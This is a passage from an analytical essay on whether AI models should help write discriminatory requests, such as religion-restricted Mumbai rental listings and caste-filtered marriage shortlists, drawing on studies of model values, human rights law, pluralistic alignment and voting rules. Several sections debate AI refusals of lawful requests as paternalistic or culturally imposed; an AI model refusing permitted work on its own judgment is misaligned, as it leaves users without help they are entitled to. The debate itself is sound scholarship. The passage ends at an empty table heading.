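A single landlord who excludes Muslims may cost a Muslim couple one extra phone call. The cost depends on how many others do the same. If a share *p* of landlords exclude the couple's group, the average number of enquiries they need to find one who doesn't is

1 / (1 − *p*)

| Share of landlords who exclude the group | Average enquiries needed |
|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 |
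| 60% | 2.5 |
| 90% | 10 |

This is an illustration, not a model of Mumbai. It assumes that one refusal doesn't change the chance of another, and it ignores rent, location and everything else that could cause an application to fail.

As more landlords exclude the group, the number of enquiries the couple need rises slowly at first and then very steeply. When the share of landlords who exclude goes from 30% to 31%, they need about 0.02 more enquiries on average. From 90% to 91%, they need 1.1 more, roughly fifty times as many. Some couples would need far more than the average. At 90% the average is ten enquiries, but about a third of couples would still be looking after that many. So helping one more landlord to exclude does the most damage where nearly all his neighbours already do, which is also where local custom is most likely to accept it.

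One objection is that landlords, not the model, decide whether to exclude Muslims. If a million landlords would have excluded Muslims without AI, then using AI to write their listings changes nothing. The number of listings matters only if the model makes landlords more likely to exclude people, perhaps by making exclusion quicker or less embarrassing, or if it changes who gets excluded.

A model could easily make an applicant's enquiries less independent. Human landlords have different prejudices and make different mistakes, so an applicant whom one landlord rejects may do well with another. If most landlords use the same model to rank applicants, those with a surname that the model marks down will be at a disadvantage almost everywhere. Asking more landlords then helps less than the formula suggests.

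Scale also changes the developer's position. Katz's Carla is one customer among a million, so her decision has no noticeable effect on the total. A developer's single decision about how its model treats such listings applies to every landlord who asks, so it can't describe its contribution as one listing at a time. If it decides that the model should decline, one company has set a rule for all those landlords, including the ones whose neighbours see nothing wrong with what they want.

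## Does declining impose outsiders' values?

A model that leaves "Hindu families only" out of a listing in Mumbai is following a rule that a company in San Francisco wrote. Critics call this cultural imposition, meaning that outsiders use their power to replace a society's values with their own.

### The case against refusing

More than a billion people use AI, but only a few companies, mostly American and Chinese, can afford to train the leading models. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang et al., 2025) observes that the people who run the American companies decide what counts as harm for hundreds of millions of users, while the Chinese government requires its country's models to embody socialist values. The Pune family had no say in either policy. To stop matchmakers from filtering by caste, India's government would have to pass a law, defend it in court and face the voters,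 whereas a developer can impose much the same restriction on its own users by retraining a model.

Outsiders who set out to improve other people's families also have a poor record. *Is Feminism Bad for Multiculturalism?* (Kukathas, 2001) describes how Australian governments took Aboriginal children of mixed descent from their parents and placed them in white foster homes, mostly with good intentions. Declining to write a marriage profile does far less harm, but those officials were also confident about what was good for families whose lives they didn't share. Kukathas thinks it is dangerous for any one tradition to dominate, even a liberal one, and using the same default answer in every country could have that effect.

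Refusals can also be paternalistic, meaning that they override people's choices for their own good. Declining the shortlist because the daughter might be happier with a wider choice implies that the family hasn't thought about the marriage, when they have probably thought about it for months. But this objection doesn't apply to refusals that protect other people, such as leaving "Hindu" out of the listing to protect Muslim tenants. The landlord may still find it condescending if the model also lectures him.

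Finally, a model may apply its rule unevenly. Suppose it readily writes a dating profile for a woman in Boston who wants Jewish men with a degree, but warns the Pune family about discrimination when they ask for a Brahmin engineer. The developer could defend the difference by pointing out that caste ranks people from birth, or that the parents are choosing. The first defence would fail if the model also helped Americans choose partners by race, and the warning would then seem to be mainly a reaction to an unfamiliar custom. Nobody seems to have tested how often this happens. A developer could also fix the inconsistency by having the model decline both requests, so unevenness alone isn't a reason to help.

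### Whose values do models express?

The charge of imposition is more serious if models' default values are foreign to most of their users, and recent studies suggest that they often are. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose between answers to everyday requests, such as for travel advice or writing help. Each person saw 20 prompts with four answers each, three of which reflected different values, for example from traditional and religious to secular. The researchers then collected 21 models' own answers to the same prompts.

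The models' English answers were almost all secular and centred on self-expression, and they matched the preferences of only 41% of people. In Hindi, some models gave more traditional answers. But people's preferences varied widely within each of the five countries, so no single set of values would have suited everyone in India or the United States.

The developer's home country makes little difference to how a model answers moral questions. Haslett and colleagues gave ten American and ten Chinese models two questionnaires, one about moral concerns such as loyalty and purity, and one about whether acts like divorce and euthanasia can be justified. They compared the models' answers with those of thousands of people in both countries. The models from both countries answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the second questionnaire, the Chinese models leaned towards American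 answers only about a tenth less than the American models did. Asking in Chinese, or telling a model that it was Chinese, moved its answers only slightly closer to those of Chinese people.

Models also adapt only slightly when told where a user lives. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker et al., 2026) tested four models on 101 questions from the World Values Survey in 13 country-language pairs, including India in Hindi. On a scale from 0 to 1, the distance between each model's answers and those of real people started at 0.31 to 0.37. The table shows how much each kind of prompt reduced that distance. A negative number means the distance grew.

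| Model | Question in the local language | Told the user's country | Asked to predict an answer from that country |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.034 |

Telling GPT-5.4 the user's country closed about 2% of the gap, while asking it to predict local opinion closed about 21%. So the model had information about local opinion that it didn't use when answering local users. Wedgwood and colleagues take no position on whether it should have used more of it. People who mention that they live in India aren't necessarily asking for the average Indian's opinion.

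*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises an earlier study of GPT models, which found that naming a country brought the models' answers closer to local ones for 71–81% of countries. That study gave the model a national identity, so the task was more like role play than helping a local user.

The prompt's language can also change what a model treats as politically neutral. But *Clash of Languages* (2026) found that these changes don't follow the supposed boundaries between Western, Hindu, Islamic and other civilisations. So a developer can't assume that a model will reflect Indian values just because the user writes in Hindi.

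Researchers can measure the general lean of models better than the position of any one model. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, gave 12 models ten survey questions that social scientists use to place countries on a map of values. Ten models answered enough questions to be placed, and all ten were in the half of the map that stresses self-expression, as earlier studies had found. Nguyen and Ahmad then compared the differences between models with the noise in each model's answers:

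noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between runs + variation between wordings) / variation between models

In 49 of 117 combinations of model and question, the noise was larger than the differences between models. Changing the tone of the instructions moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, about the distance between some countries. The evidence therefore supports the Western lean fairly well, but not the claim that a particular model has, say, Swedish rather than Canadian values.

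These surveys also don't test how models respond to exclusionary requests. A model can agree with Americans about divorce and still write the Pune family's profile. In Naik and colleagues' matchmaking audit, models rated same-caste matches higher, a preference few American liberals would share.

### Should models follow local values because values differ?

Even if models do lean towards Western values, it doesn't follow that they should adopt local ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) separates three positions that people often run together:

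- **Descriptive relativism:** societies disagree deeply and widely about morality.
- **Metaethical relativism:** moral judgments are true or justified only relative to a group's traditions, convictions or practices.
- **Toleration:** people shouldn't interfere with what others do on the basis of moral views they reject, at least when reasoning can't settle the disagreement.

The surveys support the claim that cultures disagree about morality, but that doesn't establish that morality is relative. People can disagree because one side has its facts wrong. A father in Pune and his critic might both want the daughter to be happy but disagree about whether marriages between castes last. Better evidence could settle that disagreement.

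Metaethical relativism doesn't by itself require a developer to follow local values. In its more common form, the relevant standards are those of the group making the judgment, so OpenAI's staff could judge the Mumbai landlord by Californian standards. Critics of refusal need the other form, in which the relevant standards are those of the landlord's own group. They then have to say which group's standards apply when a landlord has moved from Mumbai to Brooklyn, or when a daughter disagrees with her parents.

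Relativism doesn't imply toleration either. If moral truth varies between societies, "people ought to be tolerant" may be true in some and false in others. The philosopher David Wong tried to connect the two with an extra principle, that we shouldn't interfere with people unless we could justify it to them if they were reasonable and well informed. A developer might be unable to justify its rule to the Pune family without relying on values they don't hold. But Wong's argument only works for people who accept his principle, and a Muslim couple could ask the landlord for the same kind of justification.

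Tolerating a practice also doesn't require helping with it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration*, people tolerate a practice when they object to it but have stronger reasons to leave it alone, up to some limit. A pacifist can tolerate a shooting club without driving its members to the range. Similarly, a model that declines to write "Hindu families only" for a landlord doesn't stop the landlord from writing it.

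The biggest weakness in the case against refusing is that leaving people alone is different from helping them. This difference shrinks as people come to depend on models. If every large property portal used a model to remove such phrases, and landlords had no other practical way to advertise, declining would be close to interfering.

Toleration can be unwelcome too, because a majority that merely permits a custom still looks down on the people who follow it. The encyclopedia quotes Goethe's remark that "to tolerate means to insult". If a model helps the Pune family but makes its disapproval obvious, they may be more offended than grateful.

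The encyclopedia also warns against praising a racist's self-restraint as "tolerance", because the praise treats his prejudice as a respectable moral view. A developer makes a similar mistake if it calls a landlord's dislike of Muslims a cultural value that deserves respect.

### Whose custom is the local custom?

A developer that wanted to follow local values would still have to decide whose values to follow, because cultures change and their members disagree. Critics of caste in India have included Ambedkar and many of the people whom caste excludes. About a third of the Bengali families who advertised for spouses showed no detectable preference for their own caste. A model that treats the majority's custom as the local norm sides with the majority in a dispute among Indians.

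A model that falls back on "Indian custom" may not even identify the majority view correctly. *Common to Whom?* (2026) tested which regions' customs models choose when a question about India doesn't specify one. They chose central India 25–29% of the time, 1.25 to 1.46 times the expected rate, and most chose western India less often than expected. Pew found the most opposition to inter-caste marriage in central India. If the two studies define their regions in roughly the same way, the model might attribute stricter views to the Pune family than their neighbours hold.

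The argument from local dissent works better for housing than for marriage. Pew's survey found that most Dalits, whom the Pune family rules out, support a similar rule, but most Muslims don't share the landlord's rule. Still, not all Dalits agree, and the engineer in Pune may be one of those who disagree.

### Members who disagree with their own group

Political theorists have long debated whether a liberal state should protect minority cultures that treat some of their own members badly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka defends minority rights by appealing to the liberal values of autonomy and equality. He supports "external protections", which shield a minority from the majority's decisions. *Liberal Multiculturalism Reconsidered* connects these protections to his concern with unfair disadvantage. But he would give such rights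 only to groups that are to some degree liberal towards their own members.

Under Kymlicka's distinction, reserving the Parsi trust's flats for Parsis could be an external protection, while evicting a woman for marrying a Hindu would restrict a member's freedom. The Mumbai landlord can't use the external protection argument, because Hindus are the majority and don't need protection from Muslim tenants.

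The American political theorist Susan Moller Okin thought far fewer groups would pass Kymlicka's test than he supposed, because families often control women in private, where the control is hard to see. In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, she argues that anyone claiming rights for a group must make sure its women are consulted, not just its elders or its men.

Okin gives an example from India, where the Supreme Court ordered a Muslim man to support the wife he had divorced after about 40 years of marriage. Many Muslims objected to the court interpreting their religious law. In 1986 Parliament passed a law meant to reverse the ruling, though the court later read that law as still requiring fair provision for the wife. The government gave way to the protests and so favoured one side of a community over its divorced women. A model could do the same on a small scale if it took the Pune parents'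 instructions as their daughter's wishes.

Okin's critics accuse her of oversimplifying other cultures. Bhabha, in *Liberalism's Sacred Cow*, objects that she relies on "monolithic" portraits of migrant communities drawn from criminal cases such as wife-murder. A model would make the same mistake if it assumed that every arranged marriage is forced. But Kukathas points out that many women outside the West criticise their own traditions as Okin does, so the fact that she was an outsider is not enough reason to dismiss her argument.

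Kukathas accepts that families often bully their daughters into marriages, and he supports annulling forced ones. But he rejects Okin's wish for the state to reform communities with such customs, because elites could take control of that power too. He would not interfere with these communities as long as their members can leave. He also warns that if outsiders dismiss women's acceptance of a custom as mere conditioning, they deny those women a voice.

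Kukathas seems to give the critics their best support, but his theory doesn't oblige a model to write the Pune family's shortlist. It does count against a developer that sets out to change the family, since a distant company that tries to reform Indian families is much like the central power he distrusts. Yet he doesn't think anyone owes a community help in keeping its customs. In his view, groups must survive on their own resources, and culture doesn't excuse people from the ordinary law.

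The right to leave also gives less protection to people whom a group excludes. The daughter can leave her family, though she would lose a great deal, but a Dalit who gives up Hinduism still has a surname that many landlords recognise as Dalit.

### Human rights as a common standard

Developers could avoid choosing between Californian and local values by using standards that governments have agreed on. India ratified the International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination in 1968. The convention's definition of racial discrimination covers any exclusion or preference based on "race, colour, descent, or national or ethnic origin" that is intended to impair people's equal enjoyment of human rights, or has that effect (United Nations, 2004).

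The definition doesn't mention caste. But CERD, the UN committee that monitors the convention, said in its *General Recommendation XXIX on Article 1, Paragraph 1, of the Convention (Descent)* (2002) that "descent" includes caste and similar systems of inherited status. India's government holds that caste falls outside the definition. CERD noted this view in its 2007 observations on the country but kept its own interpretation.

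India objected to the treaty's scope and did not defend caste. IDSN's *CERD Recommendations and Comments on Caste Compiled Nov 2015* (2015) reproduces the committee's praise for the Indian prime minister, who had said in 2006 that the only parallel to untouchability was apartheid. Since India's own Constitution forbids untouchability, a model that declines to write "no Dalits" isn't bringing a foreign value to India.

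The other requests are harder to fit to these standards. The convention doesn't list religion, so it has little bearing on "Hindu families only", although the Universal Declaration of Human Rights does cover religion. On caste, Bajoria argues in *Caste discrimination, international human rights, and Hinduism* that treating it as a form of racial discrimination remains inadequate, and notes that UN bodies tried to identify caste discrimination by looking for practices of untouchability. A family can request a same-caste shortlist without engaging in any of those practices.

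Some researchers want to build human rights into the rules for models. Shany's *In Claude We Trust?* points out that Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude referred to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and that the January 2026 version includes some of the same principles, such as equal treatment, but never uses the term "human rights". He regrets the omission because people use Claude worldwide and governments have limited ability or desire to regulate it. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026) proposes testing models against UN treaties, whose authority doesn't depend on what any one population prefers.

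*UDHRBench* (2026) tested ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and Fanar against the 30 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The models rarely endorsed an outright violation, and their clearest failures concerned Articles 4 and 5, which ban slavery and torture. In one answer, a model argued that a person's willing participation respected his autonomy, although his consent was legally irrelevant. Because Articles 4 and 5 allow no exceptions, errors in applying them are fairly easy to identify. Human rights law is less clear about how a family should choose a son-in-law.

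One objection is that human rights treaties bind states, not landlords or AI companies. The convention on racial discrimination requires governments to act against private discrimination but lets them choose how. Okin notes that the Universal Declaration also states its rights as claims against governments, although women more often suffer violence from men they know. The declaration's article on marriage requires the free consent of both spouses and gives adults the right to marry regardless of race, nationality or religion. That protects the daughter if she wants to marry the Dalit engineer, but it doesn't govern whom her parents consider.

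People also dispute whether human rights are universal. In 1947, while the United Nations was debating them, the American Anthropological Association declared that nobody could show one culture's values to be better than another's. Not all anthropologists agreed, and some later campaigned for human rights. Governments have since ratified many human rights treaties, though this doesn't prove that their people agree.

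Governments seem to agree less about equality in marriage than about racial discrimination. Okin reports that several countries, including India, expressed reservations about equality in marriage when they joined the UN convention on women's rights, mostly on religious or cultural grounds. She found no such reservations to the convention on racial discrimination. If she is right, a developer can appeal to international agreement more confidently when a request excludes people by race than when it concerns family life.

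### What each side must concede

People who want models to decline have to admit that a few companies are using a power their users never gave them, and that good values don't make that power legitimate. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes letting the public help write the documents that guide models, which would make the rules more legitimate if the people whom local customs exclude also took part. Supporters of declining also have to defend refusing the Pune shortlist with a moral argument like Ambedkar's, which many reasonable families reject. They can't base the refusal on Indian law, clear treaty rules or majority opinion among Dalits.

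"Follow local custom" would also be a single rule for the whole world, imposed by the same few companies. It favours whoever has the most influence over custom, and the Muslim couple in Mumbai are as local as the landlord. If he wants to write "no Dalits", he can't call a refusal foreign. He has a somewhat better case for calling it foreign if he wants to write "Hindu families only", since India's legislators have had decades to ban such listings and have chosen not to.

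## Can pluralistic alignment settle the matter?

Pluralistic alignment means designing models to serve people whose values differ, instead of one averaged set of values. Some researchers hope it will avoid the choice between one global rule and local custom. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) set out the usual version of the idea, which has three separate aims. A model can show the range of reasonable answers, adopt a viewpoint the user requests, or match the spread of views in a population.

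### One shortlist, three aims

Suppose the Pune family are Brahmins and tell a model to "shortlist only Brahmin matches".

Showing the range of answers is called Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. If the family asked whether caste should matter in marriage, an Overton model could explain the appeal of shared customs, Ambedkar's case against marrying within one's caste, and why some parents advertise "caste no bar". But they asked for a list of names, which either includes the Dalit engineer or doesn't. The model could supply both a filtered and an unfiltered list, but the family would then have the filtered list they wanted.

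A steerable model takes on a requested viewpoint. It would apply the filter if asked to take a traditional Brahmin family's viewpoint, and object if asked to take Ambedkar's. As the model's users, the family choose the viewpoint, so in practice a steerable model would help them fully. Sorensen and colleagues accept that developers may want to rule out some viewpoints, such as hateful ones, and that the choice may be subjective or arbitrary. The developer therefore still has to decide whether a preference for one caste is an acceptable viewpoint.

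A distributional model gives each answer as often as people in some reference population would. In Pew's survey, 64% of Indian adults strongly opposed women marrying out of caste. If a developer treated that figure as support for the filter, its model would apply the filter in 64% of conversations and decline in the rest. This would serve neither the families nor the engineer, because about a third of families would be refused for no reason connected with them, and the engineer would still be missing from most lists. Families could also ask again, and they would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.36³) of getting a filtered list at least once in three attempts.

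Sorensen and colleagues don't recommend using the distributional aim like this. They have in mind tasks such as simulating survey responses, and they warn that a distributional model would often repeat common opinions, even harmful ones. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), which proposes a distributional method, suggests that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested issues. For the shortlist, though, it is hard to say what a neutral answer would be.

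All three aims work better for opinions than for acts. Two people can read the same balanced essay on caste and still disagree, but if the family's shortlist is filtered, it is filtered for the engineer too. Gabriel (2025) argues in *A Matter of Principle?* that following users' intentions, or being helpful, honest and harmless, gives a model incomplete guidance when several parties are involved. He proposes thinking of alignment as the fair treatment of people's claims. That would at least require the developer to consider what the engineer could reasonably claim from a family he has never met.

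### Collecting preferences

Pluralistic methods need data on what different people want. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people from 75 countries completed a survey about their backgrounds, their values and how they thought AI should behave. They then chatted with models about anything they liked, something that reflected their values, or something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered each opening message. Participants rated every answer on a sliding scale and continued with the model they rated highest.

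The result was 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Each conversation is linked to the participant's anonymous profile, so researchers can compare what different groups prefer. But all the participants spoke English, and they were disproportionately white, Western and educated. They also disagreed about how important it is for a model to share their values, rating it 54 out of 100 on average.

People can only choose among the answers they see. When Zhang and colleagues, who ran the five-country study of everyday requests, had models generate four answers independently, only about 15% of the sets included an answer with traditional values. Asking a single model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values" raised the share to 60%. They used this technique to build the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons from people in the same five countries. If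 all four candidate answers to a request to filter people by caste declined to do it, Indian raters couldn't tell the developer whether they wanted the filter, however many of them took part.

In both projects, people rated answers from the reader's point of view. A Dalit rater could say how he would like a model to answer his own questions, but the datasets don't record how he would feel if a model helped someone else leave him off a shortlist.

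### From ratings to a model

The standard way to train a model on ratings is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a "reward model" to predict which answer they will prefer. It then adjusts the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that when people disagree, this procedure amounts to a voting rule. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible reward model, it ranks answers by their Borda score:

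Borda score of an answer = average share of people who prefer it to another candidate answer

Suppose 100 people rank three possible replies to the Mumbai landlord. Fifty-five prefer full help, then partial help, then declining. The other 45 prefer partial help, then declining, then full help.

| Reply | Preferred to full help by | Preferred to partial help by | Preferred to declining by | Borda score |
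|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full help | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Partial help | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| Declining | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

Partial help wins because everyone finds it at least tolerable. But many developers first reduce each comparison to a majority verdict, and Halpern and colleagues show that this produces a different voting rule, Copeland, which counts how many head-to-head contests each answer wins. Full help wins both of its contests by 55 to 45, so the same 100 people would now produce a model that writes "Hindu families only". The first method would also have favoured full help if declining had not been an option. The landlord would not know that a technical decision like this had determined his answer.

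*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also found that these technical decisions matter, in an experiment where 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated answers to gender-related prompts. Raters disagreed on 85% of the answers, and the behavior of models trained on different groups' ratings differed by about three to five percentage points. The method of handling disagreement had a larger effect. Training on every individual rating reduced toxic language about 53% more than training on the majority's rating. However, the experiment measured the tone of answers, and a model can write a listing that excludes people without using toxic language.

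Another approach, Modular Pluralism (2024), uses a separate language model for each community and passes their answers to a main model. The main model can summarise the range of views or weight the communities by their share of the population. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) objects that this assumes each community model represents its community well, which is hard to test. A "Dalit model" trained mostly on what other people have written about Dalits might express those writers' assumptions instead.

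Newer methods are simpler. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to give a range of views by itself. *VISPA* (2026) needs no training. It picks out the values relevant to a request and shifts the model's internal activity towards each of them. It can serve all three aims Sorensen and colleagues described. These methods may make a model better at describing how Indians disagree about caste, but the developer still has to decide what the model should do with the Pune family's list.

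### Asking the public about the rules

Developers can also ask people about the rules themselves. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries, including India, read contentious prompts, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Researchers and models then turned the disagreements into proposed changes. After internal review, OpenAI adopted some and set others aside for reasons of principle or practicality.

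About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all had to read English. OpenAI says it is less likely to adopt a change the higher the rule ranks in the Model Spec. The rules on hateful content and fairness are at the top, so public input is least likely to change the rules that matter most in the Mumbai landlord's case. OpenAI also acknowledges that on some questions "no single default will satisfy everyone".

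The same project produced the closest existing test of public opinion on whether AI models should help someone discriminate. In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), participants rated criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. In one prompt, a manager says that women are too emotional for leadership and asks for a legal way to avoid hiring them without getting sued.

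The ratings were negative for complying as long as the advice stayed within the law, and for encouraging men-only advertisements or suggesting the same thing by other means. Participants wanted the model to state a clear moral objection but keep a neutral, non-judgmental tone. OpenAI's researchers then reduced the list to four compatible criteria, which included one against men-only advertisements "or coded equivalents" but no longer required a moral objection or neutrality.

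Another prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Under the reduced list, the response should describe the advantages factually and in a culturally sensitive tone, without praise or condemnation, and mention gender equality. Participants therefore seem to have been comfortable with a model that explains a contested custom but not with one that helps an employer exclude people.

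This is weak evidence about the shop owner's advertisement. On average, only about 17 people contributed to each prompt. The manager had also insulted women and was trying to avoid a lawsuit, whereas the shop owner may be polite and within the law. Hitzig and colleagues also warn that the reduced lists often reflect the dominant views among participants. Nobody seems to have asked a panel of Brahmins and Dalits about a caste-restricted shortlist.

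Better procedures might make public input more legitimate. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) notes that an earlier process, Collective Constitutional AI, drew up principles for a model from public input but offered no formal guarantees about how it combined people's views. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI agent represented each participant. Participants preferred this to a process with a single AI, and generally agreed that their agent had represented them accurately. But even if an agent represented a Muslim tenant perfectly, he could still lose the vote.

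### Counting the same hundred people

A hypothetical town of 100 adults has to decide whether a model should write listings like the Mumbai landlord's. Of the 80 adults in the favoured group, 70% approve of the exclusion, as do 10% of the 20 adults in the excluded group.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One person, one vote | 56 + 2 = 58 of 100 | 58% approve, so the model helps |
| Equal weight for each group | (70% + 10%) / 2 | 40% approve, so the model declines |
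| Veto for the people affected | 18 of the 20 object | The model declines, whatever the other 80 think |

The first two rules differ only in the weight *w* that they give the favoured group:

approval = 0.7*w* + 0.1(1 − *w*)

Suppose a survey finds that 70% of a majority group and 10% of a minority group approve of a discriminatory request. Overall approval is above 50% only if the majority's answers get more than two-thirds of the weight. If the majority is 80% of the population and each person counts equally, approval is 58%, but it falls to 40% if the two groups count equally. A better survey could measure each group's approval more precisely, but the developer would still have to decide how to weight the groups.

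The result of equal weighting also depends on who draws the boundaries between groups. If the developer counted the favoured group as four castes with the same views, there would be five groups. Average approval would again be (4 × 70% + 10%) / 5 = 58%, so the model would help.

A veto raises the question of who counts as affected. The landlord could say he is, since it is his flat. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy et al., 2026) avoids that question by letting any group of objectors block options in proportion to its size. Under its basic rule, people who make up a share *s* of the population can block an option if none of them approves of it and they all prefer more than a 1 − *s* share of the available options to it.

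In the town, 18 people from the excluded group and 24 from the favoured one object to full help. Suppose the options are full help, partial help and declining, and all 42 objectors rank full help last. They can block it even though 58 people approve, because they prefer two-thirds of the options to it, which is more than the 58% they need. The 18 objectors from the excluded group couldn't block it alone, because they would need to prefer more than 82% of the options to it. They could if the developer had listed six options instead of three and they still ranked full help last, since they would then prefer five-sixths of the options, or about 83%. The outcome of even a rule designed to protect minorities can therefore depend on how many options the developer lists.

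The choice of rule matters much less for the Pune family. Brahmins and people from the Scheduled Castes and Tribes gave Pew similar answers about women marrying out of caste (66% and 62% strongly opposed it). If those answers count as approval of the shortlist, the family wins under one person, one vote and under equal weighting, and a veto by the excluded group as a whole wouldn't stop them. Only a veto for each individual would help the engineer, and it would let a single objector block almost anything. But the answers may not count as approval, because a Dalit father can want his daughter to marry a Dalit without agreeing that Brahmins may reject his son unseen.

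Some people who build pluralistic tools say openly that they leave this choice to others. *PLURAL* (2026), a global dataset, records people's values as surveys found them and leaves other researchers to decide what to do about conflicting or controversial ones. *Positive Alignment* (2026) concludes that designing an AI system is "an inescapable exercise in normative choice" when values are fundamentally opposed. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists protecting minority values among the problems pluralistic alignment hasn't solved.

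Models could also change the opinions that surveys measure. Naik and colleagues warn in *Sima AIunty* of a feedback loop in which users' caste preferences shape a model's output, which then makes those preferences look objectively justified. If that happened, a later survey might find more support for the filter partly because models had been applying it.

An alternative is to look for rules that people with different values could all accept. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) argues that developers should seek principles that people widely regard as fair, and needn't find the true moral theory first. It adds that the process for choosing these principles shouldn't arbitrarily favour any party. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) similarly favours standards that the people concerned would agree on under fair and impartial conditions. If the landlord and the Muslim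 couple had to choose a rule for listings without knowing which of them would need a flat, they might well agree to ban religious exclusions. It is harder to predict what the Pune family and the engineer would agree on, since both might want to keep their freedom to choose a spouse.

### Plural values above a fixed floor

Most supporters of pluralistic alignment accept that some answers should be off limits. Sorensen and colleagues allow for "top-down restrictions", such as safety rules, on what counts as reasonable. Supporters therefore usually propose a fixed set of limits that no user, operator or country can change, and allow different values within those limits. OpenAI's limits on localisation already work roughly like this.

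Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, think the floor should come first. They name caste segregation in housing and marriage as a widely held value that a pluralistic model would have to either enforce or override, and they see "no neutral pluralistic middle option". Their four-part floor requires a model to aim for competence within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness.

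Above this floor, they say a model should adapt in two ways. It should adjust surface matters such as language, formality and assumptions about diet. It should also adapt its advice where cultures make different but legitimate trade-offs, such as between individual independence and duty to family. It shouldn't adapt to values that fall below the floor, such as a local tolerance for bribery.

Lawful discrimination, however, doesn't obviously violate this floor. The Mumbai listing can be accurate, honest, well written and legal. Kazeev and Phan reply in part that a model need not carry out every lawful request, and that safety limits on harmful output still apply. But the rule against the listing would then come from those limits, which their four principles don't supply.

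They have a better argument against the shop owner, because they treat helping with nepotistic hiring as undermining impersonal rules. But they are mainly concerned with corrupt institutions, such as a ministry that sells jobs, and a small family shop is very different.

Under their test for a legitimate trade-off, a value passes if no external benchmark makes one side clearly right and if acting on either side respects the floor. A family's wish for a Brahmin son-in-law seems to pass, although Kazeev and Phan present caste segregation as something the floor should stop a model from endorsing. To exclude the wish, they would need to add a principle of equality, and people disagree about how far such a principle should extend into private life.

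The table shows how three possible floors would treat the running cases. "Below" means the model may not help with the exclusion, and "above" means it may.

| Case | Floor of local law | Floor of equal access to homes and jobs | Floor against any selection by caste or religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-caste shortlist in Pune | Above | Above | Below |
| "Vegetarian Hindu families only" in Mumbai | Probably above | Below | Below |
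| The same listing in Brooklyn | Below | Below | Below |
| Shop owner's advertisement in India | Probably above | Below | Below |
| Parsi housing trust in India | Above | Below, unless the floor exempts vulnerable minorities | Below |
| Tiny diaspora seeking same-faith spouses | Above | Above | Below |

A floor set by local law adds nothing for people whom the law doesn't protect. The strictest floor would stop a model from helping a devout Catholic look for a Catholic husband, which few people would accept. A floor of equal access to homes and jobs has the most plausible results and resembles British and American law, but a developer that adopts it takes a position on what Indian landlords may ask for. This floor also wouldn't cover the family's shortlist, so under the steerable aim the model would adapt to the family's values and help.

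At present, developers mostly set the floor. Kazeev and Phan want them to publish each version with their reasons and let affected communities challenge it. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) also calls for a public process that respects rights, and argues that affected people need a say in the categories as well as a way to appeal against individual answers. For example, a Dalit organisation could demand that a developer add caste to its list of protected groups. A right to appeal against a single shortlist would be little use to the engineer, who doesn't know the shortlist exists.

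A developer could also take its minimum standard from the country concerned. *AMBEDKAR* (2025), a project on bias in language models, draws on constitutional principles. In India, such a standard would cover untouchability, but to cover the Mumbai listing, the developer would have to extend the Constitution's principles further than the courts have.

A model may not apply the same minimum standard in every language, whoever sets it. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 144 scenarios in which a government restricted a right, each in eight languages. Most models endorsed the restrictions noticeably more often in Hindi and Chinese than in English. They also accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights, which include housing and work, more readily than limits on civil and political rights.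 Telling a model to defend individual rights or government authority changed its answers substantially.

Some of these models are now old, and a landlord's listing differs from a government decree. But a developer that promises the same minimum standard everywhere would need to test whether its models uphold it in Hindi and Marathi, even when operators instruct otherwise, before a Muslim tenant in Mumbai could rely on it.

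## What can a model do between full help and refusal?

Whatever minimum standard a developer sets, its model still has to reply to the Mumbai landlord, and it has options besides writing the listing or refusing to.

| Reply | What the model does | Gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
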